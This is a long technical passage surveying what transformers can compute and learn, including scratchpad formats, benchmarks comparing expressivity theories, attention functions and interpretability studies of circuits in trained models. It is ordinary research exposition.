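In principle, a transformer with a scratchpad can carry out any computation, because it can write down each step of a Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) shows that generalisation to longer inputs isn't guaranteed for every such computation. With a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, any yes-or-no problem that C-RASP can solve with a scratchpad belongs to TC⁰, a class of problems solvable by fixed-depth circuits. These circuits probably can't track five objects. If they can't, the idealised learner must fail on that task when test inputs are sufficiently longer than training inputs, even with a scratchpad, though it might still succeed at twice the training length.

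One obstacle is finding the right place in a long input or scratchpad, as in copying. Kraus and colleagues solve this with signposts, unique labels for each position, like Zhou and colleagues' column letters. Longer problems need more distinct labels.

Finding the latest value of something that has changed several times is another obstacle. Suppose the scratchpad records the values of a variable as 1, 0, 1. Counting the entries gives two 1s and one 0, but so does the record 1, 1, 0, which ends in a different value. Kraus and colleagues therefore record only changes. If the variable starts at 0, the first record becomes

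0→1, 1→0, 0→1

The variable has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so its current value must be 1. The model can compare these counts instead of finding the last entry. With signposts and recorded changes, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine on longer inputs, using a scratchpad whose length grows only in proportion to the machine's running time.

A model can compute parity without signposts by writing E and O (even and odd) in turn, starting with E, until it has written one more letter than there are 1s in the input. For 1101, it writes E, O, E, O, and the last letter shows that the number of 1s is odd. With this scratchpad the model only has to compare counts, whereas updating the parity bit by bit requires it to find the next bit at every step.

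Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million parameters on inputs of length up to 30 and tested them on lengths up to 60. The new parity scratchpad worked at twice the training length, while an ordinary one failed. In tracking five objects, models using signposts succeeded up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding recorded changes improved the results further. These figures are favourable because the researchers reported the three best random starts for each format, chosen partly by their results on longer inputs.

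The formats also helped three older language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, without any further training. Examples with numbered signposts improved their results on longer problems. When the models had to give the final values of variables in a program without writing out any reasoning, they did much better if comments in the code listed each old and new value. However, the researchers supplied those comments, and for many real problems it isn't obvious what a model should label or which changes it should record.

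## What the cases share and how well theories predict them

The eight tasks so far demand very different computations, but trained transformers solve them with a small set of operations.

| Task | Operation needed | What helps or hinders in attention | What training finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out a token | Find one token at any position | Scores depend on content, but softmax leaves some weight on every distractor | A focused head that blurs on longer inputs |
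| Majority and parity | Count the ones | An average gives their share, but one flipped bit barely changes it | Majority: a rule that holds on longer strings. Parity: a fragile solution or none |
| Modular addition | Add two angles | A head adds up its inputs | Mostly the pizza algorithm |
| Hidden Markov process | Update a belief after each token | Weights can fall with distance but can't be negative | A sum of separate corrections, which the MLP adjusts |
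| Induction and chained lookups | Find a match and copy what followed | A score compares only two tokens | A two-layer circuit, with further layers doubling the number of hops |
| Regression in the prompt | Fit a line to the examples | A head can weight labels by the similarity of their inputs | One layer: a gradient step. Many layers: a faster method |
| State tracking | Apply updates in order | The number of layers is fixed | Combining runs of steps, sometimes after computing parity |
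| Copying, sorting and adding | Find the right token at each step | Heads match content well and distant positions badly | Rules that extend to longer inputs if they need no arithmetic on positions |

Some heads in these networks look up a single token. Others add up one contribution from every token, and an MLP or a later layer then corrects errors in the sum. For example, the MLP doubles an angle in modular addition and lowers an exaggerated belief in Mess3. Deeper networks combine partial results in pairs.

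Training is hardest when no single token gives any evidence about the answer, though networks can still learn such tasks if only a few tokens matter. This explanation came after the experiments, but a good theory should predict which tasks are easy before anyone trains a network.

### Seven theories and 19 tasks

Altabaa and colleagues worked out what seven theories predict for 19 tasks, and wrote new proofs where a prediction was missing. Six of the theories concern expressivity, and the seventh, sensitivity, concerns learnability. The last three columns count the predictions that matched the results of three experiments.

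| Theory | A task is easy if … | Trained length | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | heads that each attend to one earlier token can do it, which allows for the order of events but not for counting in cycles | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | a circuit of fixed depth can do it with AND, OR and NOT gates | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | such a circuit can do it with majority-vote gates as well | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
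| C-RASP | a fixed program can do it by counting earlier tokens and comparing the counts | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC (massively parallel computation) | many machines with small memories can do it in a fixed number of rounds of messages | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle) | wherever one cuts the input, a short summary and a few tokens from the first part are enough to finish | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
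| Sensitivity | average sensitivity grows more slowly than the input | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always answer "hard" | never | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

The first experiment tested networks on new inputs of the length they had trained on. Each network had four layers, a width of 256 and rotary encoding, and trained on 256 to 65,536 examples of one task at one length between 8 and 256. The second experiment trained networks on lengths up to 32 and tested them on lengths up to 256, using the 27 combinations of size and position encoding mentioned in the first section. The third gave five pretrained language models a description of the task, three solved examples and a new input of up to 128 items, with reasoning switched off.

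On most tasks, Altabaa and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that always giving the best single answer scored 0 and getting every answer right scored 100. They called a task easy if at least one network or model scored 90 or more at the greatest length. In the second experiment, the same network also had to score at least 90 at every shorter length. On a balanced yes-or-no task, a score of 90 means that 95 per cent of answers were correct.

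| Task | Trained length | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND or OR of all bits | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Majority | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Parity | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Retrieving an item by its index | Easy | – | Hard |
| AND/OR, or parity, of two or three indexed bits (2 tasks) | Hard | – | Hard |
| AND/OR, or parity, of two or three hidden bits (2 tasks) | Easy | Easy | – |
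| Binary addition | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Nested brackets of one or two types, at most four deep (2 tasks) | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Nested brackets of one type, any depth | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Nested brackets of two types, any depth | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| One-hop induction | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Two-hop and three-hop induction (2 tasks) | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Is this connection on the list? | Hard | Hard | Easy |
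| Is there a path between two points? (directed and undirected) | Hard | Hard | Hard |

C-RASP had the highest score of the seven theories on trained networks. In the first experiment, TC⁰ and MPC did slightly worse than a rule that labels every task hard. For the pretrained models, that rule did better than every theory. Sensitivity applies to only a few tasks. Of the nine it covers in the first experiment, it predicted six correctly, while C-RASP predicted eight.

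In the first experiment, 34 of the seven theories' 40 "hard" predictions were correct, but only 47 of their 83 "easy" ones were. These scores are rough, because Altabaa and colleagues deliberately included tasks on which the theories disagree, and several tasks are close variants of each other. C-RASP's predictions were correct on just one more task than the star-free theory's in the first experiment.

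Some of the grades also rest on very few runs. Brackets of one type at any depth count as easy on longer inputs because of one network out of 135. That network had no position encoding apart from a special first token. With rotary encoding, the networks in the first experiment solved this task only up to 64 pairs of brackets. No encoding worked for every task. For example, relative encodings did well on one-hop induction, and sine and cosine encodings did well on retrieval from a limited range of positions.

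### What each theory leaves out

Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO all assume hard attention, which cannot average over the whole input. They therefore predict that majority is difficult, which is wrong for the small networks.

C-RASP makes the opposite error. It models averaging well, but what a program counts must be set before the item it needs is identified. A program can count each possible item separately and select one later if the number of items is fixed, but no fixed program is large enough if that number grows with the input. C-RASP therefore predicts that retrieval by index is hard, although small networks learned it at every length tested. It also rules out one-hop induction, which five of the 27 combinations learned well enough to handle inputs eight times longer than the training inputs.

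Altabaa and colleagues prove that this gap can be exponential. Suppose a prompt lists 1,024 pairs, each with a different ten-bit key and a value of +1 or −1, and ends with a query for the value of one key. A softmax head of width 12 can solve this by scoring each key on how closely it matches the query. In their construction, the right pair and the query token each get 42 per cent of the weight. The query token has value 0, and the other 1,023 pairs share the remaining 16 per cent, which is too little to change the sign of the answer.

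A C-RASP program must preserve all 1,024 values in its counts until the query arrives. With s counts, each between 0 and 1,024, this requires

1,025ˢ ≥ 2¹⁰²⁴

so s must be at least 103. For twenty-bit keys, the softmax head needs a width of 22, while C-RASP needs more than 52,000 counts.

The difference also appeared in training, where softmax networks always reached 100 per cent accuracy with up to 64 pairs, while networks restricted to uniform attention fell to about 55 per cent, close to chance. Limited vector size can't fully explain the drop, since 64 counts are enough for 64 pairs and the larger networks had vectors of 256 components. Uniform attention probably also makes the solution hard to learn.

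TC⁰ and MPC include both averaging and retrieval, but they classify 17 of the 19 tasks as easy, while the small networks learned only eight at full length. TC⁰ circuits can simulate transformers, but researchers believe that transformers can't do everything these circuits can. MPC and BAPO limit only how much information moves between positions and allow unlimited computation at each one. Both therefore classify tracking five objects as easy, although a transformer of fixed depth probably can't do it at every length. BAPO also has no proven relation to transformers.

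### Failures of learning and failures of expressivity

Four theories correctly predicted that parity is hard, and three of them attribute the difficulty to expressivity. But the networks failed even on strings of eight bits. There are only 256 of these, and each network was trained on each string about 2,000 times on average. With the largest training set, accuracy on the training examples was still between 50 and 59 per cent. An expressivity limit that applies as strings grow without bound can't explain failure on strings this short.

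Yet Hahn and Rofin trained a smaller transformer on 25-bit parity, and 39 of their runs converged. They used about 20 times as many examples as Altabaa and colleagues, and about five times as many training steps. Their model also had no causal mask and used learned position vectors, and they trained it on squared error with weight decay and a lower learning rate.

Neither experiment shows which of these differences matters. The number of training steps plausibly does, because a shorter run could end on the plateau that came before the sudden drop in Hahn and Rofin's loss. The two results are compatible if transformers can learn parity on short strings but don't do so reliably. In that case, the "hard" grade describes one training budget and one kind of network, and does not show whether a solution exists.

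Chained lookups show a similar contrast. Altabaa and colleagues' four-layer networks solved two hops only on strings of eight symbols and never solved three hops. Three layers are enough for either task in principle, and Sanford and colleagues' four-layer networks solved four hops on longer strings. The most likely reason for the difference is that Sanford and colleagues included easier examples in training, whereas Altabaa and colleagues trained a separate network for each number of hops, but other settings differed too.

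The result for the list of connections is less clear-cut. When the training signal covered every connection, networks learned the task at every length tested except 128 points, where the best run scored 87, just below the threshold. But this version also put the question before the list, so the network could check each connection as it arrived instead of searching afterwards. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra signal from that of the new order.

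The tasks with a few relevant bits show that two steps a network can learn separately can be hard to learn together. Small networks could learn the parity of two or three hidden bits whose positions never changed, though on strings of 64 or more bits at most one run in 25 succeeded. They could also retrieve a single item by its index. They failed when they had to compute the parity of bits specified in the input. The AND and OR versions of this task were solvable up to lengths between 16 and 64, and more data seemed to help.

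All six expressivity theories correctly predict that path-finding is difficult, but networks failed even on graphs with only eight points. As with parity, a limit that applies as inputs grow can't explain failure on inputs this small. A theory of what transformers learn would have to include the training signal, the mixture of examples and the length of training. Of the seven theories, only sensitivity addresses learning.

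These theories also explain little about several of the cases in the table at the start of this section. Modular addition with a fixed modulus has finitely many inputs, so a large enough lookup table solves it, and expressivity in this sense can't explain why a network adds angles on a circle instead. The answers in Mess3 and regression are probabilities or real numbers, while the theories mostly concern discrete answers.

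### Pretrained models

Without reasoning, the pretrained models reliably solved only the two tasks that amount to checking whether a list contains a particular item. These results are not fully comparable with those of the small networks, because a small network learns one task from thousands of examples, while a pretrained model has to recognise the task from a description and three examples. The pretrained model's result depends on whether its earlier training happened to produce a suitable procedure. That may be why always predicting "hard" was more accurate than the theories here.

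Reasoning affects the results far more than the choice of model does. With reasoning, GPT-5 solved tasks including parity, three-hop induction and path-finding. Its failures on binary addition were partly due to the token limit, since between 3 and 25 per cent of its answers, depending on the format, ran out of tokens. However, excluding those answers would not change the grade.

The other four models were GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Altabaa and colleagues tested only GPT-5 with reasoning, so their results don't show how stronger models released later in 2026 would do.

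### Infinitely wide transformers

*Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers* (Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel, 2024) instead calculates the bias directly, in the limit where the number and size of the attention heads go to infinity. In this limit, the functions computed by a network with random weights follow a known probability distribution, called a Gaussian process. With suitable noise and weight decay, training amounts to updating this distribution by Bayes' rule, so the initial distribution is the inductive bias.

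In this limit, one can split the target function into components. After N examples, the network has learned the following fraction of each:

λ / (λ + σ²/N)

Here σ² is the noise and λ measures how strongly the architecture favours the component on the training data. If σ² is 1 and λ is 0.01, the network needs 100 examples to learn half of the component.

The values of λ add up to about 1, so the components share a fixed total. Before training, the model treats all positions alike except the last. If shuffling the earlier tokens also leaves the data's distribution unchanged, components that shuffling can turn into one another must have equal λ. With 100 earlier tokens, components that compare single positions come in groups of 99, so each can have a λ of at most about 1/99. Those that depend on pairs of positions come in groups of about 4,850. A function that ignores order isn't in such a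 group, so its λ can be larger and it can be much easier to learn.

This bias helps explain why majority is easy, but it doesn't explain why parity is hard, because parity ignores order too. The symmetry argument sets only an upper limit on λ, so something else must make parity's λ small. Real text is not fully symmetric, though Lavie and colleagues found an approximate symmetry of this kind in a collection of Wikipedia articles.

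Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, ask how much computation a learned algorithm can require. They say that a transformer "captures" a task if it learns the task on inputs up to some size T₀ and then needs only a few more examples to handle larger ones. For inputs of size T, the allowance is

C₀ · log(T/T₀)

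so every doubling of the input size permits the same number of extra examples. This is less strict than length generalisation, which permits none. They allow the extra examples because dilution can force a transformer to readjust its attention even when it has learned the right method.

A single pass through an ordinary transformer on T tokens takes a number of operations proportional to T², since every token may attend to every other. An infinitely wide transformer could in principle compute far more, but Davidovich and Ringel prove that one can approximate its predictions in roughly T³ operations when training barely changes its internal features. Such a network therefore can't learn a task if every method that solves it on most inputs takes longer than that. If wide finite networks approach the infinite limit as expected, the bound falls to about T² and also covers networks whose features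 change substantially.

In their experiments, transformers captured induction and sorting. They also captured the search for a three-token string on average, though individual runs varied. They failed to capture shortest paths, minimum cuts (the set of connections with the lowest total weight whose removal separates two points) and the parsing of a formal grammar. The T² bound predicts only the failure on parsing, since it doesn't rule out the other two tasks. Like TC⁰, it correctly excludes some tasks but doesn't show that the rest are learnable.

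### Can one architecture suit every task?

Even if the bias of attention helps on some tasks and hurts on others, it is hard to design one that works better on many tasks at once. Teney and colleagues replaced softmax and the MLP's activation function with tuned curves. Among the algorithmic tasks, the few benefits that carried over from one task to another did so mainly between closely related tasks, such as addition with the digits in normal and reversed order.

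Within a single task, the tuned curves sped up learning and, on several tasks, removed most of the variation between random starts. Some of the tuned networks also stayed accurate at widths where standard ones failed. For copying, Teney and colleagues trained the weights on strings of up to 10 tokens but tuned the curves on strings of up to 15. New networks with these curves copied strings of 16 to 20 tokens better than before, though far from perfectly. Some of the preference for rules that extend to longer inputs can therefore come from the architecture.

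The gains on text carried over even when the researchers switched between characters and word fragments as input units. The gains may have been small because researchers had already spent years selecting language model designs that suit text. Teney and colleagues leave open whether tuning on several algorithmic tasks together would find curves that suit all of those tasks.

Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026), in *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, tried a simpler compromise, which is to use different attention functions in different heads. They trained language models with 124 million parameters and 12 heads per layer, replacing softmax with a sigmoid in 0, 3, 6, 9 or all 12 of them. With t visible tokens, a sigmoid head gives each one the weight

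1 / (1 + t · exp(−score))

A token's sigmoid weight depends on its own score and on t, but not on the other tokens' scores. Suppose one token among 100 has a score of 5 and the rest have 0. Softmax and the sigmoid both give it a weight of 0.60. If a second token also scores 5, softmax reduces the weight of each to 0.38, while the sigmoid leaves both at 0.60. A sigmoid head can therefore attend strongly to many tokens at once.

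The choice hardly mattered on held-out text of the kind used in training. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 21.26 with softmax alone and 21.79 with sigmoids alone. Kang and colleagues then tested the models on 15 other kinds of text without further training.

| Text | All softmax | Half and half | All sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 133.7 | 140.1 | 152.9 |
| News | 24.5 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
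| Computer code | 14.4 | 13.8 | 11.7 |
| Biomedical papers | 64.3 | 60.5 | 47.2 |
| Scientific preprints | 105.0 | 99.5 | 76.9 |

Two models that fit their training data almost equally well can behave very differently on other data, as they should if their inductive biases differ. Softmax tended to do better on short, informal text and sigmoids on long, technical documents. Kang and colleagues suggest that a few words carry most of the information in a tweet, while later parts of a proof or program depend on many earlier ones.

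Not every result fits this explanation. For example, softmax alone did worst on a set of short, empathetic conversations. No single ratio was best on every kind of text, but mixtures were the safer choice, since one of the two pure models came last on 13 of the 15 kinds. These results don't show whether the pattern holds in models thousands of times larger, where broader training data leave fewer kinds of text unfamiliar.

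## What the bias means for interpreting trained models

Knowing what attention does easily should help researchers find the algorithm inside a trained model, because it shortens the list of candidates. Piotrowski and colleagues used the Mess3 process alone to predict the attention pattern and when one head would not be enough. Language models are a harder test, because nobody knows in advance which algorithms they contain.

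### Readable circuits in sparse models

The structure of attention lets researchers study a head's query-key and output-value circuits separately and isolate what each head adds to the residual stream. This is easiest in a network with few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

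They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each choice, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still make it with the rest of the network frozen at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense transformer with the same training loss. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance on its task.

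The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. The first MLP computes two signals at the opening mark, one that is positive for both kinds of mark and one whose sign depends on the kind. A later head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so it attends to the opening mark whatever its kind and copies the kind to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A head with nearly uniform attention averages a signal that marks opening brackets, and a second head responds only if the average is high enough. The average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of opening brackets, so this method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among 100 tokens give an average of 0.02, less than the 0.05 from one opening bracket among 20. Gao and colleagues found that long nested lists did make the model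 write one bracket instead of two. Such lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models rely on an average too.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, unlike those in dense models.

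It is less clear how much sparse circuits reveal about dense models. In a preliminary test, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps that translate between its internal vectors and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other kind.

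### Attention weights as explanations

Many people interpret a head by looking at its attention weights. But what a source token s adds at a destination d also depends on its value vector:

contribution of s to d = A(d,s) · W v(s)

Here W is the matrix that maps the head's output back to the residual stream. A weight of 0.9 adds a vector of length 0.09 if W v(s) has length 0.1, while a weight of 0.1 adds one of length 0.5 if W v(s) has length 5. Another head can cancel the contribution, as the opposed heads in the regression models partly do, or later layers may not use it. Because the weights must sum to one, some heads put most of their weight on an "attention sink", often the first token, when they have little to add.

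The debate over whether attention explains a model's output began with models that classify text using one attention layer on top of an encoder. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is removed, and found weak agreement for recurrent encoders. They also shuffled the weights and searched for very different ones that would leave the output nearly unchanged. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that many such alternatives existed.

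A reply titled "Attention is not not Explanation" questioned the assumptions behind these tests. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the reply found the alternative weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that their models might be unlikely to produce such weights. Weights that a model would never produce are poor evidence about the ones it does.

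Jain and Wallace also found better agreement for encoders without recurrence. One likely reason is that a recurrent encoder mixes information from other words into each vector, so the weight on a position no longer reflects a single word. The same problem arises in the deeper layers of a transformer.

Later experiments gave further reason to doubt that attention weights measure importance. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) altered texts so that the researchers knew which words predicted the label. The models were more than 97 per cent accurate, but their attention varied widely over 11 training runs and sometimes favoured irrelevant words. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks on which attention weights agreed well with other measures. They concluded from experiments with people that, even on these tasks, attention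 maps do not work as explanations for increasing trust and reliance.

Attention weights still accurately show which positions a head reads from, but not how much the model's answer depends on what the head reads.

### Ablation and patching

Researchers have to change a component to find out whether it matters. In ablation, they set its output to zero or to its average and measure how much worse the model performs. In patching, they run the model on two prompts, such as "12 + 30 =" and "45 + 30 =", and copy an internal vector from the first run into the second. If the answer moves from 75 towards 42, the vector contains information about the first number, and the model uses that information. Path patching restricts the change to one route through the network, which separates a component's direct effect on the output from its effect through later layers.

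These tests can show whether a component matters on the prompts tested. But a small effect from ablation may mean that other components do the same job. Two algorithms may also depend on the same components, as with the clock and pizza methods of modular addition and the two methods of tracking permutations, so researchers need tests that give different results for the candidate algorithms.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced attention patterns with short Python programs. A language model wrote one program for each of the 1,664 heads in four models, after seeing examples of the head's attention weights. The researchers measured how well a program's weights Â matched the real weights A:

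overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

If the real weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the program puts all the weight on the first token, the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54 per cent. With the best program for each head, the mean overlap on simple stories was 69 per cent for GPT-2, 74 per cent for TinyLlama and 79 per cent for Llama-3B.

They then replaced heads with programs, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16 per cent. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000 per cent before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. But in TinyLlama, deleting the first quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them, probably because many were attention sinks. A program that closely matches such a head explains little about the model's behaviour. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads did less harm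 than deleting them at every level tested. However, the programs reproduce only the attention weights, so they don't explain what the heads copy.

### Counting characters to break a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with lines of fixed width. The model has to compare the space left in the line with the length of the next word, but its input tokens don't come with a character count. The researchers wrapped prose at 28 widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places at every width.

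The model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a twisted curve. When the researchers averaged its vectors for each count from 1 to 150, six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variance. A curve can keep 150 counts apart using vectors of similar length, whereas a straight line would need some very long ones.

Several heads build this curve together. Each important head in the first layer attends to the previous line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its weight over recent tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so a head that switches after 10 tokens and can reach 20 more would signal about 40 characters at first and about 120 once the line break is out of range. The head also corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Each estimate is rough, but the heads switch at different points, so their sum is much more precise. Five heads in the first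 layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reached 0.97. The attention heads affected this representation four times as much as the MLPs.

Other heads detect the approaching end of the line. Their query-key circuits rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. One such head gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters are left. Its output is a weighted average, so it can't be more curved than the vectors it averages. After finding the first of these heads, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there must be others. The heads usually come in groups of about three, each most sensitive at a different distance from the end of the line.

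Interventions support this account. Removing the six dimensions that represent the count substantially worsened the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break, and substituting a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker in lists of code changes. Inserting it into ordinary prose diverted their attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break to which the model had given a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

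*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines. Removing the dimensions that represent the count had no effect early in training but did more and more harm as the curve formed.

General knowledge of attention was not enough to find this mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues first tried patching and linear readouts but made little progress, because they did not yet know that the model stores the line width separately from the count, and only at line breaks. They found the relevant quantities with an automatic method that breaks each internal vector into a few active features out of millions of possible ones. They did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

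### Trigonometry or a bag of heuristics

Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about how some of the same models do arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied sums of two numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They describe the vector for each number as a "helix" that combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle of period 10, for example, gives the last digit.

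To test this description, they patched the fitted helix into the model in place of the real vector. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of the right answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. Attention heads move both numbers to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix of the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Of the 20 most important heads, 11 mainly moved the two numbers, five wrote the finished sum to the output, and four did both.

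Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines. Their evidence is therefore stronger for how the model represents the inputs and the sum than for how it computes the sum.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on all four basic operations. In Llama3-8B, the components they identified accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance, and about 200 neurons per layer were enough in the later MLPs. Many neurons respond to a simple pattern, such as a subtraction whose result is between 150 and 180, and raise the logits of matching answers. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to such patterns.

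Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the problems that fit it by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy on other problems usually fell less. Because each problem fits several patterns, the model didn't fail completely. But the researchers chose the categories themselves, and a neuron's match to a pattern only had to reach a set threshold, so the classification could miss structure that the neurons share.

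*Arithmetic in the Wild* suggests how the two accounts might fit together. The 28 addition neurons it found in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A single neuron can look like a heuristic; one, for example, responds to odd sums. But the outputs of each group add up to a vector that points to the right remainder. Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in that layer's MLP reduced it only to 86 per cent.

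This doesn't settle the dispute for other models or operations. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that heuristics and exact computation can coexist in one model, and that its tests don't identify a single algorithm.

The same Llama model is also an example of how an orderly representation can mislead. It places the months on a circle but computes an ordinary sum before converting it to a month. At the last token, the circle appears only in layers 22 to 25, after the sum in layer 18. When the researchers patched part of the vector for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, not 2 or "February".

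In both accounts of arithmetic, attention mainly moves the numbers to the last token, and the MLPs do the calculation. The bias of attention therefore predicts much less about arithmetic than about line breaks, where attention heads do most of the counting.

### Training models to be programs

Some researchers avoid the search for circuits by training models they can convert into code. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restrict a transformer so that each head follows a readable matching rule and each MLP works like a lookup table. Training starts with mixtures of possible rules and gradually narrows each one to a single rule. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from another restricted design, the Discrete Transformer.

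In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) tested the 2023 method on nine tasks, counting an answer as correct only if every token was right. The table shows some of the best programs from their main comparison.

| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Counting how often each value appears | 100% | 100% |
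| Matching two types of bracket | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Ranking values by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |

Even the program with a perfect score for counting answered 6 when given seven copies of the number 4. Reading the code showed that the program counted to seven correctly but had no label for 7, because no training example had needed one. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, five retrained models answered all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values correctly. Better-balanced training data also raised the share of correct additions to 58 per cent, and the best recipe reached 76 per cent.

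Readable code did not always make the algorithm understandable. The ranking program counted correctly, but its learned output weights turned the counts into wrong answers. The researchers could explain individual errors but not the whole method. Sharpening a model's mixed rules can also destroy its solution. At one point in training, an addition model got 90.5 per cent of answers right with its mixed rules, but the program extracted from it got only 14.2 per cent right.

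### Translating ordinary transformers into code

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from transformers trained in the usual way. They first rewrite each one as an equivalent program in D-RASP, a relative of RASP that keeps softmax attention. Each route through the heads becomes a separate variable, expressed in tokens and positions instead of the arbitrary components of the residual stream. The rewriting works only if a linear map can replace layer norm with little effect on the output.

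The first version of the program can be very long. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent symbol, it had 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then remove lines that have little effect and, where possible, replace learned matrices with simple rules such as "the key equals the query". This reduced the four-layer network's program to three lines, which count the symbols by averaging and choose the one with the largest share.

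The networks were trained on inputs shorter than 50 tokens. A translation counted as successful if the program matched the network's predictions on at least 90 per cent of inputs of up to 150 tokens.

| Type of task | Successful translations, networks that generalised to longer inputs | Successful translations, networks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

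Several programs matched what theorists had proposed. For copying distinct tokens, the method recovered an induction head. For sorting, it found a head that attends most to the smallest number above the current one, as in the RASP-L program, followed by an MLP that turns the head's blurred average into a clear choice. But it also found two different programs for copying strings in which tokens can repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens cannot.

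These are the most direct signs so far that networks which generalise to longer inputs often contain short programs. The contrast between the two columns partly results from the test itself, though, because a network that behaves erratically on long inputs has no regular behaviour there for a short program to match. When Huang and colleagues required a match only at the training lengths, they could translate some of these networks but not others. The five failures among the formal languages also show that this method can fail to extract a short program from a network that generalises. In at least one of the five, the linear replacement for layer norm did not work.

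Huang and colleagues have not applied the method to language models. They doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, but they think parts of one might be translatable, because language models contain induction heads like the one recovered from the copying network.
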